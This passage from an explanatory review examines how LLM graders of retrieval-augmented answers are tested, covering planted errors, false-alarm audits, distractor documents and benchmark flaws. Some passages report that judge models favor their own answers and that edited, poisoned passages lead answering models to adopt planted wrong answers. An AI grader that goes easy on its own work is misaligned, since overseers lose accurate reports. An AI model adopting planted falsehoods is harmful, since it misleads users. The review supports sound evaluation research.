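| Asserted the original value | – | 0 of 42 |
| Reported conflicting evidence | 3 of 3 | 46 of 51 |
| Refused or found the evidence insufficient | 23 of 24 | 130 of 376 |
| Went off-task or avoided the altered fact | – | 25 of 606 |
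| No behavior label | – | 8 of 9 |
| Total | 1,139 of 1,371 (83%) | 209 of 1,087 (19%) |

Selvam and Ghosh report counts for each behavior but not pooled rates. Adding up those counts across behaviors gives a catch rate of 83% and an apparent false positive rate of 19%.

The adoption labels greatly affect the catch rate. The graders flagged 1,348 of the 2,458 verdicts, or 55%. A tester who assumed that every answer written from altered passages contained the planted error would report this as the catch rate.

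Answers that gave both values were caught least often, at 67%. An answer that mentions both 48% and 35% contains a supported figure, which may be enough for some graders to pass it.

A false positive rate of 19% would make these graders nearly useless for many purposes, because in a system where 4% of answers are unsupported, only about 15% of flagged answers would be unsupported. But 176 of the 209 apparent false alarms were for refusals or conflict reports, and the graders never flagged an answer that simply gave the original value. This pattern suggests that the high rate comes from something about the refusals and conflict reports, or from how the test scores them.

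### Correct flags that count as false alarms

The label records only whether the answer adopted the planted error, but the grader was told to flag any factual error. A correct flag on a different error therefore counts as a false alarm.

One question asked how recent changes at the SEC, the US markets regulator, had affected the reporting of operating leases. GPT-5.4's answer did not repeat the planted alteration, which concerned the SEC's enforcement work. But it did say that the recent changes had moved more leases onto company balance sheets, citing the accounting standard ASC 842. Grok was right to flag this, because the original passages attribute ASC 842 to a different body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, and do not connect it to any SEC change. Grok's verdict is nevertheless among the 209 apparent false alarms.

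To find out how common this was, a human reviewer checked 88 verdicts against the original passages.

| Automatic scoring | Reviewed | What the reviewer found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caught | 23 | 21 genuine catches, 1 flag with a wrong explanation, 1 wrong label |
| Missed | 9 | 6 genuine misses, 3 answers that had not really adopted the error |
| False alarm | 25 | 22 other real errors, 2 answers that had adopted the error after all, 1 unclear case |
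| Rightly passed | 31 | 31 sound answers |

None of the 25 apparent false alarms was a genuine one.

This finding depends partly on how the reviewer treated refusals. An answering model might read altered passages that conflict with one another and accurately report the conflict. The grader, which reads the original passages, would find no conflict and flag the report as false. Because the reviewer judged answers strictly against the originals, such a flag could count as catching a real error, even though the test created the error by giving the two models different documents. Selvam and Ghosh acknowledge that a reader concerned only with the planted errors would call some of these flags artifacts of the test.

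The graders flagged 46 of 51 conflict reports, but this is weak evidence of how they would treat such reports in a deployed system, where the answering model and the grader usually read the same passages. An accurate report of a conflict would then match the passages the grader reads.

Other testers treat flagged refusals as mistakes by the grader. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical RAG system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its developers ran Lynx-70B, a model trained to detect hallucinations, on 2,989 answers. Lynx caught almost all hallucinations but also flagged refusals and incomplete answers, and its precision was only 36% to 57%. GPT-5 then classified each flagged answer as a contradiction, an unsupported addition, an omission, a refusal or an unclear case. The developers counted only contradictions and unsupported additions as hallucinations, so a flag on a plain refusal is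 a false alarm whatever the passages contain.

Either rule can work, but the two can give very different false positive rates for the same grader. A tester can avoid the dispute by reporting refusals in a separate row.

### What 25 reviewed cases can establish

None of the 25 apparent false alarms checked was genuine. By the rule of three, up to about 12% of apparent false alarms could still be genuine. If that limit applied to all 209, at most about 25 would be genuine. Most of the other flagged answers would contain real errors and no longer count as sound, so the false positive rate would be at most 25 in roughly 900, or 3%. At a base rate of 4%, this would raise precision from about 15% to about 55%.

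The catch rate would change much less, from 83% to 85% if all 209 apparent false alarms were real catches. The mismatch between label and task therefore mainly distorts the false positive rate, the figure that matters most when errors are rare.

However, the audit cannot establish the 3% figure, because the reviewed cases were not a random sample of all the apparent false alarms. Selvam and Ghosh sampled up to 12 cases for each combination of answer behavior and outcome, 153 in all, and the reviewer completed the first 88 in shuffled order. Refusals account for 62% of the apparent false alarms but only 8 of the 25 reviewed, while off-task answers account for 12% of the apparent false alarms and 10 of the 25 reviewed. None of the eight refusals was a genuine false alarm, but with so few cases, up to 31% of all flagged refusals, or about 40 verdicts, could still be genuine false alarms.

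The audit also had only one reviewer, so it does not measure how often a second person would agree. That matters because many of the cases depend on whether a hedge or a refusal is a factual error, and reasonable people could disagree about this. Selvam and Ghosh present the audit as a way to find out why the apparent false alarms occur, and do not use it to estimate how many are genuine.

The catch rate is uncertain for a similar reason. In three of the nine reviewed misses, the answer had not really adopted the planted error. If the same were true of a third of all 232 misses, the catch rate would be about 88%. But three out of nine is compatible with a true share anywhere from 12% to 65%. The reviewer also checked none of the answers that gave both values, where graders missed the most.

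A tester can reduce the mismatch by checking which claim the grader names as wrong. If that claim is the planted error, the grader has caught it. A reviewer can then sort the remaining flags into other real errors, wrong labels and false alarms, as Selvam and Ghosh recommend. This takes more work than automatic scoring, but the reviewer reads only the flags that don't match the planted error.

### Grading answers from the same model

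Developers often use one model both to write answers and to grade them, which raises the worry that it will overlook its own mistakes. Since all three graders judged every answer, the experiment can test this for planted errors. These are the catch rates on the validated records:

| Grader | Answers by GPT-5.4 | Answers by Grok 4.3 | Answers by Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
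| Grok 4.3 | 77.8% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

Reading along a row is misleading because the errors in some models' answers are probably harder to catch. GPT-5.4 caught 78.1% of the errors in its own answers and 83.2% of those in Gemini's, but Grok shows a bigger gap between the same two sets of answers, so GPT-5.4's lower rate on its own answers is probably not due to leniency.

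Selvam and Ghosh instead compare graders on the same answer. They count a flag as 1 and a pass as 0, then take the score given by the model that wrote the answer and subtract the average of the other two graders' scores. If Gemini flags its own answer and only one of the other graders does, the difference is 1 − 0.5, or +0.5. A negative average across answers would mean that models flag their own answers less often than the other graders do.

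Across all answers that adopted the planted error, the average difference was −0.5 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to +1.7). The experiment therefore showed no sign that models overlook planted errors in their own answers, and an average leniency of much more than three points is unlikely.

The pooled figure is a better guide than the separate figures for each model, which look less reassuring (−3.8 points for GPT-5.4, −3.7 for Grok and +6.0 for Gemini). The separate figures mix a grader's leniency toward its own answers with its general strictness, and averaging over the three models largely cancels the differences in strictness. Gemini caught more errors than the other two graders in every model's answers, by about 8 points on GPT-5.4's, 4 on Grok's and 6 on its own, so its +6.0 is what a generally strict grader would score.

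When an answer avoided the planted error, however, graders flagged it 4.3 points less often if they had written it themselves (interval −6.6 to −2.0). Selvam and Ghosh attribute this gap to the mismatch between label and task rather than to leniency. Their own audit makes that explanation doubtful. If most flags on these answers are correct, a grader that flags its own answers less often is missing more real errors in them.

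The gap disappears when the analysis leaves out refusals, conflict reports and off-task answers, so any leniency is limited to those. One possible explanation, which the experiment does not test, is that a model applies the same standard of sufficient evidence when it answers and when it grades. If it refused because the evidence looked thin, it may also accept the refusal when it reads the original passages as a grader.

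Studies of other grading tasks have found much stronger self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 clinical questions and then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it, and all eight models favored their own answers. Showing the models' names reduced the effect slightly.

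The size of the effect, and even its direction, can depend on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower (out of 5). Ranking also leaves more room for taste than checking whether a passage gives a figure of 48% or 35%. A model may simply prefer its own style and level of detail.

A definite criterion does not always remove the effect. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a test. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it. The comparison uses different outputs from different models, so it cannot separate favoritism from repeated mistakes. A model that misunderstands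 a programming problem while writing the code may misunderstand it again while grading.

That distinction limits how far the near-zero result applies to RAG. The planted errors in Selvam and Ghosh's experiment came from the documents, not from the model's own reasoning, so a grader reading accurate passages had no particular reason to repeat them. But a model that misreads an accurate passage may well misread it again as the grader, and a test with altered passages would not reveal this.

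An earlier study of self-preference in RAG, *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2024), offers less support than it seems to. In it, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rated passages written by people and by the two models. When the prompt asked how well a passage answered a question, GPT-3.5 showed no significant preference for its own passages. Llama 2 still preferred its own, and on one of the two question sets its preference was stronger than under a general quality prompt. Both models were choosing passages to answer from, not checking a finished answer for errors.

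### Whether the graders used the passages or their memory

When a grader flagged an error, it cited an altered passage in 94.0% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the grader and the answering model. Questions in the source collection have about 15 passages each, with about three of them altered on average, so choosing passages at random would succeed about 20% of the time. The claim that the grader named as wrong contained the exact planted value in only 71.0% to 83.6% of cases, which Selvam and Ghosh attribute to paraphrasing.

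This is good evidence that the graders could locate the error, but they may not have needed the passages to notice it. A model that learned during training about the 48% rise could recognize 35% as wrong and only then look for a passage to cite. The model's memory and the original passages agree in this test, so a correct verdict could come from either.

To separate the two, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave graders a false reference by replacing the correct answer to a question with another name or term, then asked whether a candidate answer matched it. A grader that follows its instructions should accept an answer that matches the false reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. Across the graders, accuracy fell especially sharply when the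 candidate answer matched the false reference.

GPT-5's result suggests that newer models can follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training, so the graders in Selvam and Ghosh's experiment may have relied mainly on the passages. But Lee, Hwang and colleagues used short answers as references, and following one is easier than finding a discrepancy among 15 passages. Whether graders rely on the passages or on their training matters most for a company whose documents are private. If training contributed to the 83% catch rate, graders would catch fewer errors about refund periods or internal rules that were not in their training data. A tester can check this by altering facts that the grader could not have learned in training.

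### Planted failures in research agents' work

Planting a failure and hiding it from the grader also works for research agents, which produce long reports and a record of every search. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built 472 pairs, each containing an agent's original work and a version with a single planted failure. They edited the agent's record or report and left its sources unchanged. Some failures resemble unsupported claims in RAG, such as citing a source that does not support the statement. Others concern the research process, such as repeating the same search without learning anything new.

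Two people checked that the edited version in each pair contained the intended failure and the original did not. They agreed strongly (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Labels checked this way are more reliable than labels based on one model's judgment.

A grader scored each version separately and succeeded if it gave the original a higher score. GPT-OSS-120B had the best success rate on reasoning failures, at 45.7%. GPT-5.3-codex had the best rates on failures in the use of search tools (54.5%) and in the final report (47.5%). No model did well on all three types of failure.

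These figures measure something different from the 83% catch rate for altered passages, so the large gap between them can be misleading. A grader fails on a pair if it gives both versions the same score, and one small flaw in a long report may not change a score on a five-point scale. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning pairs, which is worse than random scoring, so it probably gave most pairs equal scores. The graders may have detected some flaws but judged them too minor to affect the overall score.

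Scoring individual passages of a report instead of the whole raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. In practice, a grader that works this way has to judge every passage, and each additional judgment could produce a false alarm.

Comparing two versions of the same work also avoids the mismatch that complicated Selvam and Ghosh's results. Wang and colleagues do not assume that the original is free of errors, but any other error appears in both versions, so it should not favor either one. However, this method cannot produce a false positive rate, because the grader never has to decide whether a report is acceptable. A developer who wants to know how many sound reports a grader would reject has to test it on reports that someone has checked and found sound.

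## Tests that add irrelevant documents to what the grader reads

Selvam and Ghosh's graders read only the original passages for each question. A deployed grader usually reads whatever the search returned, including documents unrelated to the claim. A tester can reproduce this without changing the correct verdict by adding unrelated text, such as the parking rules in the refund example, to the reference passages.

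As the number of irrelevant documents grows, some graders approve more unsupported claims, and others wrongly flag more supported ones. Part of this difference comes from the rule each grader uses to combine what it finds in different passages.

### Rules for combining passages

Many graders compare a claim with one passage at a time and then combine the results. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small entailment models, counts a sentence as supported if the model finds that at least one document supports it.

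Each distractor gives the grader another chance to approve an unsupported claim by mistake. If that chance is 1% per distractor and the mistakes are independent, ten distractors would make the grader approve 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, of the unsupported claims it would otherwise catch. A catch rate of 85% would fall to 0.85 × 0.904, or about 77%. The real drop is probably smaller, because mistakes cluster on vague claims. A distractor is more likely to seem to support a vague claim than one with a name and a date.

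The false positive rate can't rise under this rule, since adding a number to a list never lowers the largest one. It may even fall, if a distractor seems to support a sound claim that the grader had wrongly flagged. Graders that return probabilities behave the same way. One of the scores in *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) takes the highest entailment probability that any document gives to each sentence, then rates the answer by its worst sentence:

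suspicion = 1 − min over sentences ( max over documents P(document entails sentence) )

An extra document can lower this score but never raise it.

All this assumes that the distractors don't split up the reference passages. *Luna* (2024), which also takes the highest support across windows of text, notes that naive splitting causes false alarms when the support for a claim is scattered. A distractor inserted between two halves of the evidence can push them into different windows, and neither half may be enough to support the claim alone.

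A stricter rule flags a claim if any passage contradicts it. The same 1% error now causes sound claims to be flagged, and ten distractors produce a false contradiction for 9.6% of them. The risk is higher for longer answers. Checking five sound claims against ten distractors takes 50 comparisons, and the chance of at least one false contradiction is 1 − 0.99^50, or just under 40%.

Some systems report conflicting evidence instead of resolving it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) test one such fact-checking procedure in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* It returns "supported" when it accepts supporting evidence and no contradicting evidence, "refuted" in the reverse case, and "conflicting" when it accepts both and nothing resolves the conflict. One misread distractor can therefore change a correct "supported" to "conflicting". Whether that counts as a false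 alarm depends on how the developer handles "conflicting" verdicts.

### RT4CHART's two readings

RT4CHART, Yu and colleagues' pipeline, combines these rules. In its first reading, it checks each claim against the text one window at a time. If any window contradicts the claim, the claim counts as contradicted, even if other windows support it. If no window contradicts it, one supporting window is enough for it to count as supported. A claim that no window supports or contradicts counts as absent.

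The free-trial example has four sentences of rules. Only the free-trial plan can receive a promotional extension (1), only new users who verify their identity are eligible (2), the trial lasts 14 days (3), and eligible users may request one extension of seven days (4). Windows of two sentences that overlap by one give these results:

| Claim in the answer | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | After first reading | After second reading |
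| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Absent | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days | Absent | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Verified new users can extend once by seven days | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Supported |
| The trial includes priority email support | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

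The third claim needs sentences 1, 2 and 4, and no window contains all three, so the claim is supported only in the second reading, which covers the whole text. The prompt for that reading depends on the first result. If the claim was absent, the model searches from scratch. If it was supported or contradicted, the model also receives the window that produced the verdict and decides whether the verdict still holds given the rest of the text.

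The usual 25-sentence windows overlap by ten sentences, so a new one starts every 15 sentences. A 40-sentence context needs two windows. Adding 150 sentences of distractors creates ten more, each of which is another chance of a false contradiction for every claim. The second reading can reverse such an error, but its prompt also points the model back to the window that caused it.

Yu and colleagues did not inject distractors, so their results bear on this only indirectly. The second reading raised the catch rate from 65.5% to 71.8% on the set of 408 answers, and from 88.1% to 92.0% on a larger set of 2,675 that they had relabeled. Their precision figures imply that false alarms also rose, from about 11 to 13 per 100 answers with a hallucination on the smaller set and from about 21 to 26 on the larger. The second reading can recover scattered support, but more answers went from approved to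 rejected than the reverse.

The results for different window settings offer weak evidence that extra comparisons increase false alarms. With windows of 15 sentences, raising the overlap from five sentences to ten doubles the number of windows. False alarms rose from about 43 to 51 per 100 hallucinated answers, even though more overlap should keep neighboring sentences together and so reduce false alarms from split evidence. A rule that lets one contradiction decide the verdict would produce such a rise. The catch rate slipped from 90.7% to 89.5%. With windows of 25 or 35 sentences, however, a larger overlap made almost no difference to false alarms. Yu and colleagues also report that the pipeline tends to flag sound answers when the retrieved text is redundant or contradicts itself.

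### HalluMix: seven graders with shuffled and unrelated text

Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025) test graders with real distractors in *HalluMix*. They work at Quotient AI, which sells the grader that came first in their comparison.

The benchmark has 6,500 examples, half supported and half not, taken from collections of entailment pairs, summaries and question answers. To make unsupported examples, Emery and colleagues paired summaries with the wrong documents, or replaced a correct answer with another name, date or number from the same passage. From the entailment collections, they used statements that the text contradicts or doesn't settle.

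They then split each source text into chunks of whole sentences and shuffled the chunks, because search results often arrive out of order. Finally, they added ten random chunks from unrelated documents to the supported examples and none to the unsupported ones.

HalluMix reports precision and catch rate but no false positive rate. Because half the examples are unsupported, the false positive rate f follows from the catch rate c:

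f = c × (1 − precision) / precision

The last column below comes from this formula. The resulting rates also reproduce the reported accuracies to within about 0.3 points.

| Grader | Accuracy | Precision | Catch rate | False positive rate (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotient Detections | 82.1% | 76.4% | 93.2% | 29% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 80.8% | 74.4% | 94.4% | 32% |
| Patronus Lynx 8B | 80.8% | 75.4% | 91.9% | 30% |
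| Ragas | 78.7% | 71.9% | 95.0% | 37% |
| Azure Groundedness | 78.4% | 78.1% | 79.5% | 22% |
| Vectara HHEM-2.1-Open | 74.9% | 71.5% | 83.6% | 33% |
| Vertex AI Grounding | 72.7% | 66.8% | 91.5% | 45% |

Azure's figures leave out 304 of the longest examples, which it could not process, so they probably flatter it.

Six of the seven graders flagged more than a quarter of the supported examples. In a system where 4% of answers are unsupported, Quotient's two rates would mean that about 12% of the answers it flags are unsupported. All seven graders date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

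Some of the worst results came from long summaries. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which judges one sentence at a time, was right on only 50.9% of the examples from a collection of government reports. Emery and colleagues say that it caught close to 100% of unsupported summaries. If half of the government-report examples were unsupported, it must have flagged nearly every supported one as well.

They suggest that a sentence loses its meaning when a grader reads it without its neighbors. Flagging a whole summary because of one bad sentence would have a similar effect. Lynx, which reads the response and all the chunks as continuous text, judged 94.3% of the same examples correctly, so at least one grader can handle long, noisy input. The near-perfect catch rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the unsupported summaries describe a different document.

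### Why distractors on one side give away the label

Emery and colleagues added no random chunks to the unsupported examples because a chunk might happen to support the claim. This concern is reasonable, especially in this benchmark. If a summary is unsupported only because it is paired with the wrong document, a chunk drawn at random from the rest of the collection could come from the right one.

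But this choice ties the distractors to the label. In one supported example, the claim is that Hironobu Sakaguchi created Final Fantasy, and the documents include a news story about a pet pig, a note on a thrash metal album and a sentence about ancient Egypt. One unsupported example comes with a single passage about a football game. A program could score very well without reading the claim, by passing every example whose documents jump between subjects or perhaps by counting the chunks.

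Nothing suggests that the seven graders used this shortcut. The risk is greater for a grader that is trained on HalluMix or has its threshold set on it, because training can make a model depend on the kind of padding it has seen. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, compared training a small multiple-choice classifier on short texts only with training that included texts padded with office boilerplate. The padded training raised accuracy by 27.6 points when the test texts were also padded with boilerplate and by 13.2 points when they had encyclopedic padding, but lowered it by 2.0 points when the padding came from other classification tasks.

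The design also distorts the scores of graders that have never seen the benchmark, because HalluMix measures the catch rate on short inputs and the false positive rate on long ones. If two graders perform equally well without distractors, but extra text makes the first stricter and the second more lenient, HalluMix will score the second higher. It counts the first grader's added false positives but not the hallucinations the second misses in long inputs.

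| | Catch rate, no distractors | Catch rate, distractors | False positive rate, no distractors | False positive rate, distractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter with extra text | 85% | 90% | 10% | 25% |
| More lenient with extra text | 85% | 70% | 10% | 5% |

With distractors, both graders have a balanced accuracy of 82.5%. HalluMix would combine the first column with the last, which would give the stricter grader 80% and the lenient one 90%. Its results would not show that the lenient grader misses 30% of unsupported claims when distractors are present.

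A lenient grader needs only one supporting passage. HalluMix adds distractors only to supported examples, where they can help such a grader but not hurt it, as long as they leave the evidence intact. This design can create a ten-point gap between equally good graders, so Quotient Detections' 1.3-point lead over the next two graders is small by comparison.

### A test with four cells

The repair is to give the same distractors to supported and unsupported answers, and to run each answer without them as well. With the refund policy as the reference passage, the test looks like this:

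| Documents the grader reads | Answer: "within 30 days" (supported) | Answer: "within 60 days" (unsupported) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund policy | False positive rate without distractors | Catch rate without distractors |
| Refund policy and ten unrelated documents | False positive rate with distractors | Catch rate with distractors |

HalluMix fills only the top-right and bottom-left cells. With all four filled, the difference between the rows shows how the distractors affect each error rate. The two answers in a row come with the same documents, so neither the documents' length nor their mix of subjects reveals the label.

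The tester still has to remove distractors that happen to support the claim. Excluding every document that shares a source with the answer removes the most obvious ones. A reviewer or a strong model can then compare each remaining distractor with the claim and discard any that supports it. The tester also has to remove distractors that contradict a supported claim. Using the grader under test as the filter would spoil the result, because it would discard exactly the documents it misjudges. If another model does the filtering, a person should check what it rejects, because the test needs documents that only look like support.

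Extra documents make the input longer as well as less relevant, and the four cells can't separate these effects. To find out which one matters, a tester can compare several kinds of distractor of equal length, as Hu and colleagues did for answering models. The reference passage should be in the same position in every cell that has distractors, or its position should vary at random.

Another condition removes the refund policy and leaves only the distractors. Neither answer should then have support, so the grader approves one only if a distractor happens to support it, the grader misreads a document, or it relies on what it learned in training. Pavlíček and colleagues ran a similar test on 300 real-world claims, using passages that fact-checkers had collected for other claims. Their single judges and their multi-step procedure should have declined to decide, but they gave a verdict on 7% to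 14% of the claims. Pavlíček and colleagues do not count all of these verdicts as errors, and some may be true, because the models could have learned the answer in training. For a RAG grader, however, approving an answer from memory is an error even if the answer is true.

This design needs fewer answers than a comparison of separate samples because each answer serves as its own control. The same is true when two graders judge the same answers.

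### Experiments that hold the claim and evidence fixed

Few published tests add irrelevant passages to a fixed claim and its evidence and then report both error rates, though two experiments from 2026 come close.

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, buried evidence in an unrelated Wikipedia text about llamas. They varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and placed the evidence at 11 positions from beginning to end. Five open models then judged whether the evidence supported or refuted each claim. These are the accuracies of three of them on FEVEROUS, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles, with the evidence in the middle of the text for the last two columns:

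| Model | Claim alone | Claim and evidence | With filler, best length | With filler, worst length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 82% | 63% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62% | 82% | 83% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 82% | 83% | 76% |

The smallest model did worse with evidence inside 16,000 tokens of llama facts than with no evidence. The larger models handled the added text much better, and their accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with its length. Qwen3-32B did worst with about 4,000 tokens and best with 16,000. Overall, accuracy was usually higher when the evidence was at the beginning or end of the text.

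The filler is the same for supported and refuted claims, which avoids HalluMix's main flaw. But Bernardelle and colleagues give only accuracy for the runs with filler. Half of the FEVEROUS claims are supported, so an accuracy of 52% means the catch rate and the false positive rate were only about four points apart. It does not show whether the model was approving nearly everything or flagging nearly everything, which a developer would need to know. Every claim was either supported or refuted, so the experiment did not test claims that are absent from the evidence.

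Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, report both rates, but they chose the added passages by keyword search rather than at random. They studied AI agents that save short notes about past conversations. A grader checked whether the conversation supported each note, first using only the passages the agent had cited, and then with up to 12 added passages as well. The wider conversation supported 313 of the 391 notes but not the other 78.

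With the extra passages, the catch rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 15.4% to 19.2%, a difference of three notes, and its false positive rate barely changed (from 9.6% to 9.9%). The other two models, Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.3-70B, approved more unsupported notes, but also more of the supported notes whose citations had been incomplete. Gemma's approval rate for those supported notes rose from 58.0% to 95.5%. Much of this was appropriate because the models had better evidence, but the same passages also seem to have made unsupported notes look better supported.

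Liu and Zhao also built controlled examples to find out why. Suppose a note says that a user moved to Boston because of a new job. One passage mentions the move and another mentions the job, but nothing connects them. Using matched irrelevant passages as a control, they found that several plausible facts of this kind can make the unsupported connection harder to reject. Since a real search returns related text, random distractors, like those in HalluMix, may understate how often a grader approves an unsupported claim in real use.

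Other studies compare short and long inputs without adding anything to either. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) had models choose the better of two answers, and counted a choice only if it stayed correct when the answers swapped places. Accuracy generally fell as the documents got longer, more for GPT-4o than for the stronger model o1. However, the short and long inputs came from different tasks. When models had to choose the answer better supported by the documents, o1 scored 84.4% on question answering, with an average context of 414 tokens, and 59.2% on summaries, with an average of 1,754. Summaries may be harder to judge regardless of length. This test also can't produce a false positive rate, because the model has to choose one of the two answers.

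*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) has the same limits, but it compares two models on inputs of different lengths. GPT-5.6's accuracy in choosing between two responses stayed at about 81% as the input grew from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Kev-4B, a small model that returns only a decision, scored 78.0% at 4,000 tokens and about 20 points lower at 8,000. Since GPT-5.6 did equally well at every length, the longer items were probably not much harder apart from their length, which seems to have been a problem for Kev-4B.

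In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), adding irrelevant text barely changed the F1 of most models that judged whether requests and replies were safe. Those models did not have to find evidence in the added text, so the result may not carry over to graders that do.

Some small graders can read only a limited amount of text. The classifier that Khan and T tested reads 512 tokens, including the question and the options, and drops the rest without warning. It was right 60% of the time when the decisive text came first, and 38% when that text followed 100 tokens of boilerplate. When the text fell beyond the limit, accuracy was 26.4%, about the same as guessing, but the classifier's confidence was unchanged. If distractors push a reference passage past a grader's limit, the grader cannot read the evidence for any claim that depends on that passage. The resulting flags look like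 poor judgment, so a tester should record how much of each input the grader read.

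## Tests in which the answering model and the grader read the same distractors

A grader that reads the same false refund policy as the answering model should pass the answer "within 60 days", as in the earlier example. So when a grader in such a test passes a wrong answer, the tester has to find out where the wrong claim came from before counting the verdict as a mistake.

### The ceiling on what a support grader can catch

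*RAGCHECKER* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts wrong claims by their source. A language model splits an answer into claims and compares each one with a reference answer. A claim counts as incorrect if the reference answer does not entail it. The tool then looks for each incorrect claim in the retrieved passages. A passage counts as relevant if it entails at least one claim in the reference answer.

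| Source of the incorrect claim | Name of the measure | Correct verdict on support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A relevant passage | Relevant noise sensitivity | Supported |
| An irrelevant passage | Irrelevant noise sensitivity | Supported |
| No retrieved passage | Hallucination | Unsupported |

A passage needs only one useful statement to count as relevant, so a relevant passage can still lead a model to make wrong claims. For example, a refund page might give the right refund period but an outdated processing fee.

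Suppose an answer about refunds makes ten claims, four of them wrong. Two of the wrong claims come from outdated lines on the refund page, one comes from an old forum post that the search also returned, and one has no source at all. A perfect grader of support flags only the last one, so it catches 25% of the wrong claims. A better model or prompt can't raise this figure as long as the grader's task is to check support. If s is the share of wrong claims that the documents support:

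ceiling = 1 − s

For an imperfect grader that flags unsupported claims at rate c and supported ones at rate f, the share of wrong claims it flags is:

c × (1 − s) + f × s

With the rates used earlier (85% and 10%), this comes to 29%, which is above the ceiling. The grader exceeds the ceiling only because it wrongly flags some supported claims, which make up about a quarter of its catches. It would flag true supported claims at the same rate.

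Ru and colleagues tested eight systems on 4,162 questions from ten domains. The systems combined two search methods, BM25 and the stronger E5-Mistral, with four models that are now old. These are the results for two of the models, as shares of all claims, with the ceiling calculated from them:

| Search and answering model | Incorrect | From a relevant passage | From an irrelevant passage | From no passage | Ceiling |
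| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25, GPT-4 | 39.0% | 26.2% | 4.1% | 8.7% | 22% |
| E5-Mistral, GPT-4 | 38.0% | 28.9% | 3.5% | 5.7% | 15% |
| BM25, Llama 3 70B | 40.9% | 30.4% | 5.3% | 5.1% | 12% |
| E5-Mistral, Llama 3 70B | 39.4% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 8% |

Across all eight systems, the ceiling ranges from 8% to 22%, and better search lowered it. With E5-Mistral instead of BM25 as the retriever, the share of GPT-4's claims that no passage supported fell from 12.1% to 7.1%, but the share that were incorrect fell by only one percentage point. A developer who tracked only whether passages supported the claims would see a large improvement, but users might hardly notice it.

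The true ceilings are probably higher, because a claim counts as "incorrect" here if it is absent from the reference answer, even if it is a true detail copied from a passage. If half of the supported "incorrect" claims in the first row were true, and all the unsupported ones were false, the ceiling would rise from 22% to 36%. Llama 3 70B did the splitting and checking, so its errors also affect the figures.

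### How often a false passage replaces a right answer

The ceiling depends on how readily the answering model adopts false content. But a wrong answer doesn't prove that the false passage caused it, since the model might have been wrong without any documents.

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) first asked each model the questions without documents and kept only those it answered correctly. They then edited one statement in a passage to support a particular wrong answer. For one question, the correct answer was *Tomb Raider* and the edited passage supported *Uncharted*.

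The instructions also came in two versions. The strict version told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, while the permissive version let it overrule them using its own knowledge. The table shows how often models switched to the planted answer on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, averaged over three positions of that answer within the passage.

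| Model | Strict | Permissive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| Average of seven large models, including these two | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Average of four small open models | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Average of four models trained to search | 48.0% | 37.6% |

Six annotators checked 1,000 of the edits across five question sets, and 88.1% met every requirement, such as supporting the planted answer and leaving no trace of the original. Excluding the failed edits slightly widened the gap between the results for the two instructions.

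When the passages were accurate, the seven large models were about equally accurate on TriviaQA under both instructions, so the strict instruction didn't help them there, and it made them more vulnerable to false passages. These results may not hold for a company's private documents, which the model has no knowledge of its own about.

A support grader would tend to favor the strict instruction, because answers copied from the edited passage are supported and correct answers from memory are not. A developer who compares prompts by support score could therefore choose the one that gives more wrong answers when a document is wrong. Zhou and colleagues did not run a grader on these answers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

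### Misleading posts from real discussions

An edited passage contains an explicit falsehood, but real documents often mislead in subtler ways. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called RAGuard from 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had rated. They collected 16,331 related documents from Reddit and asked models whether each claim was true or false. Every prompt warned that the documents might be unrelated or wrong.

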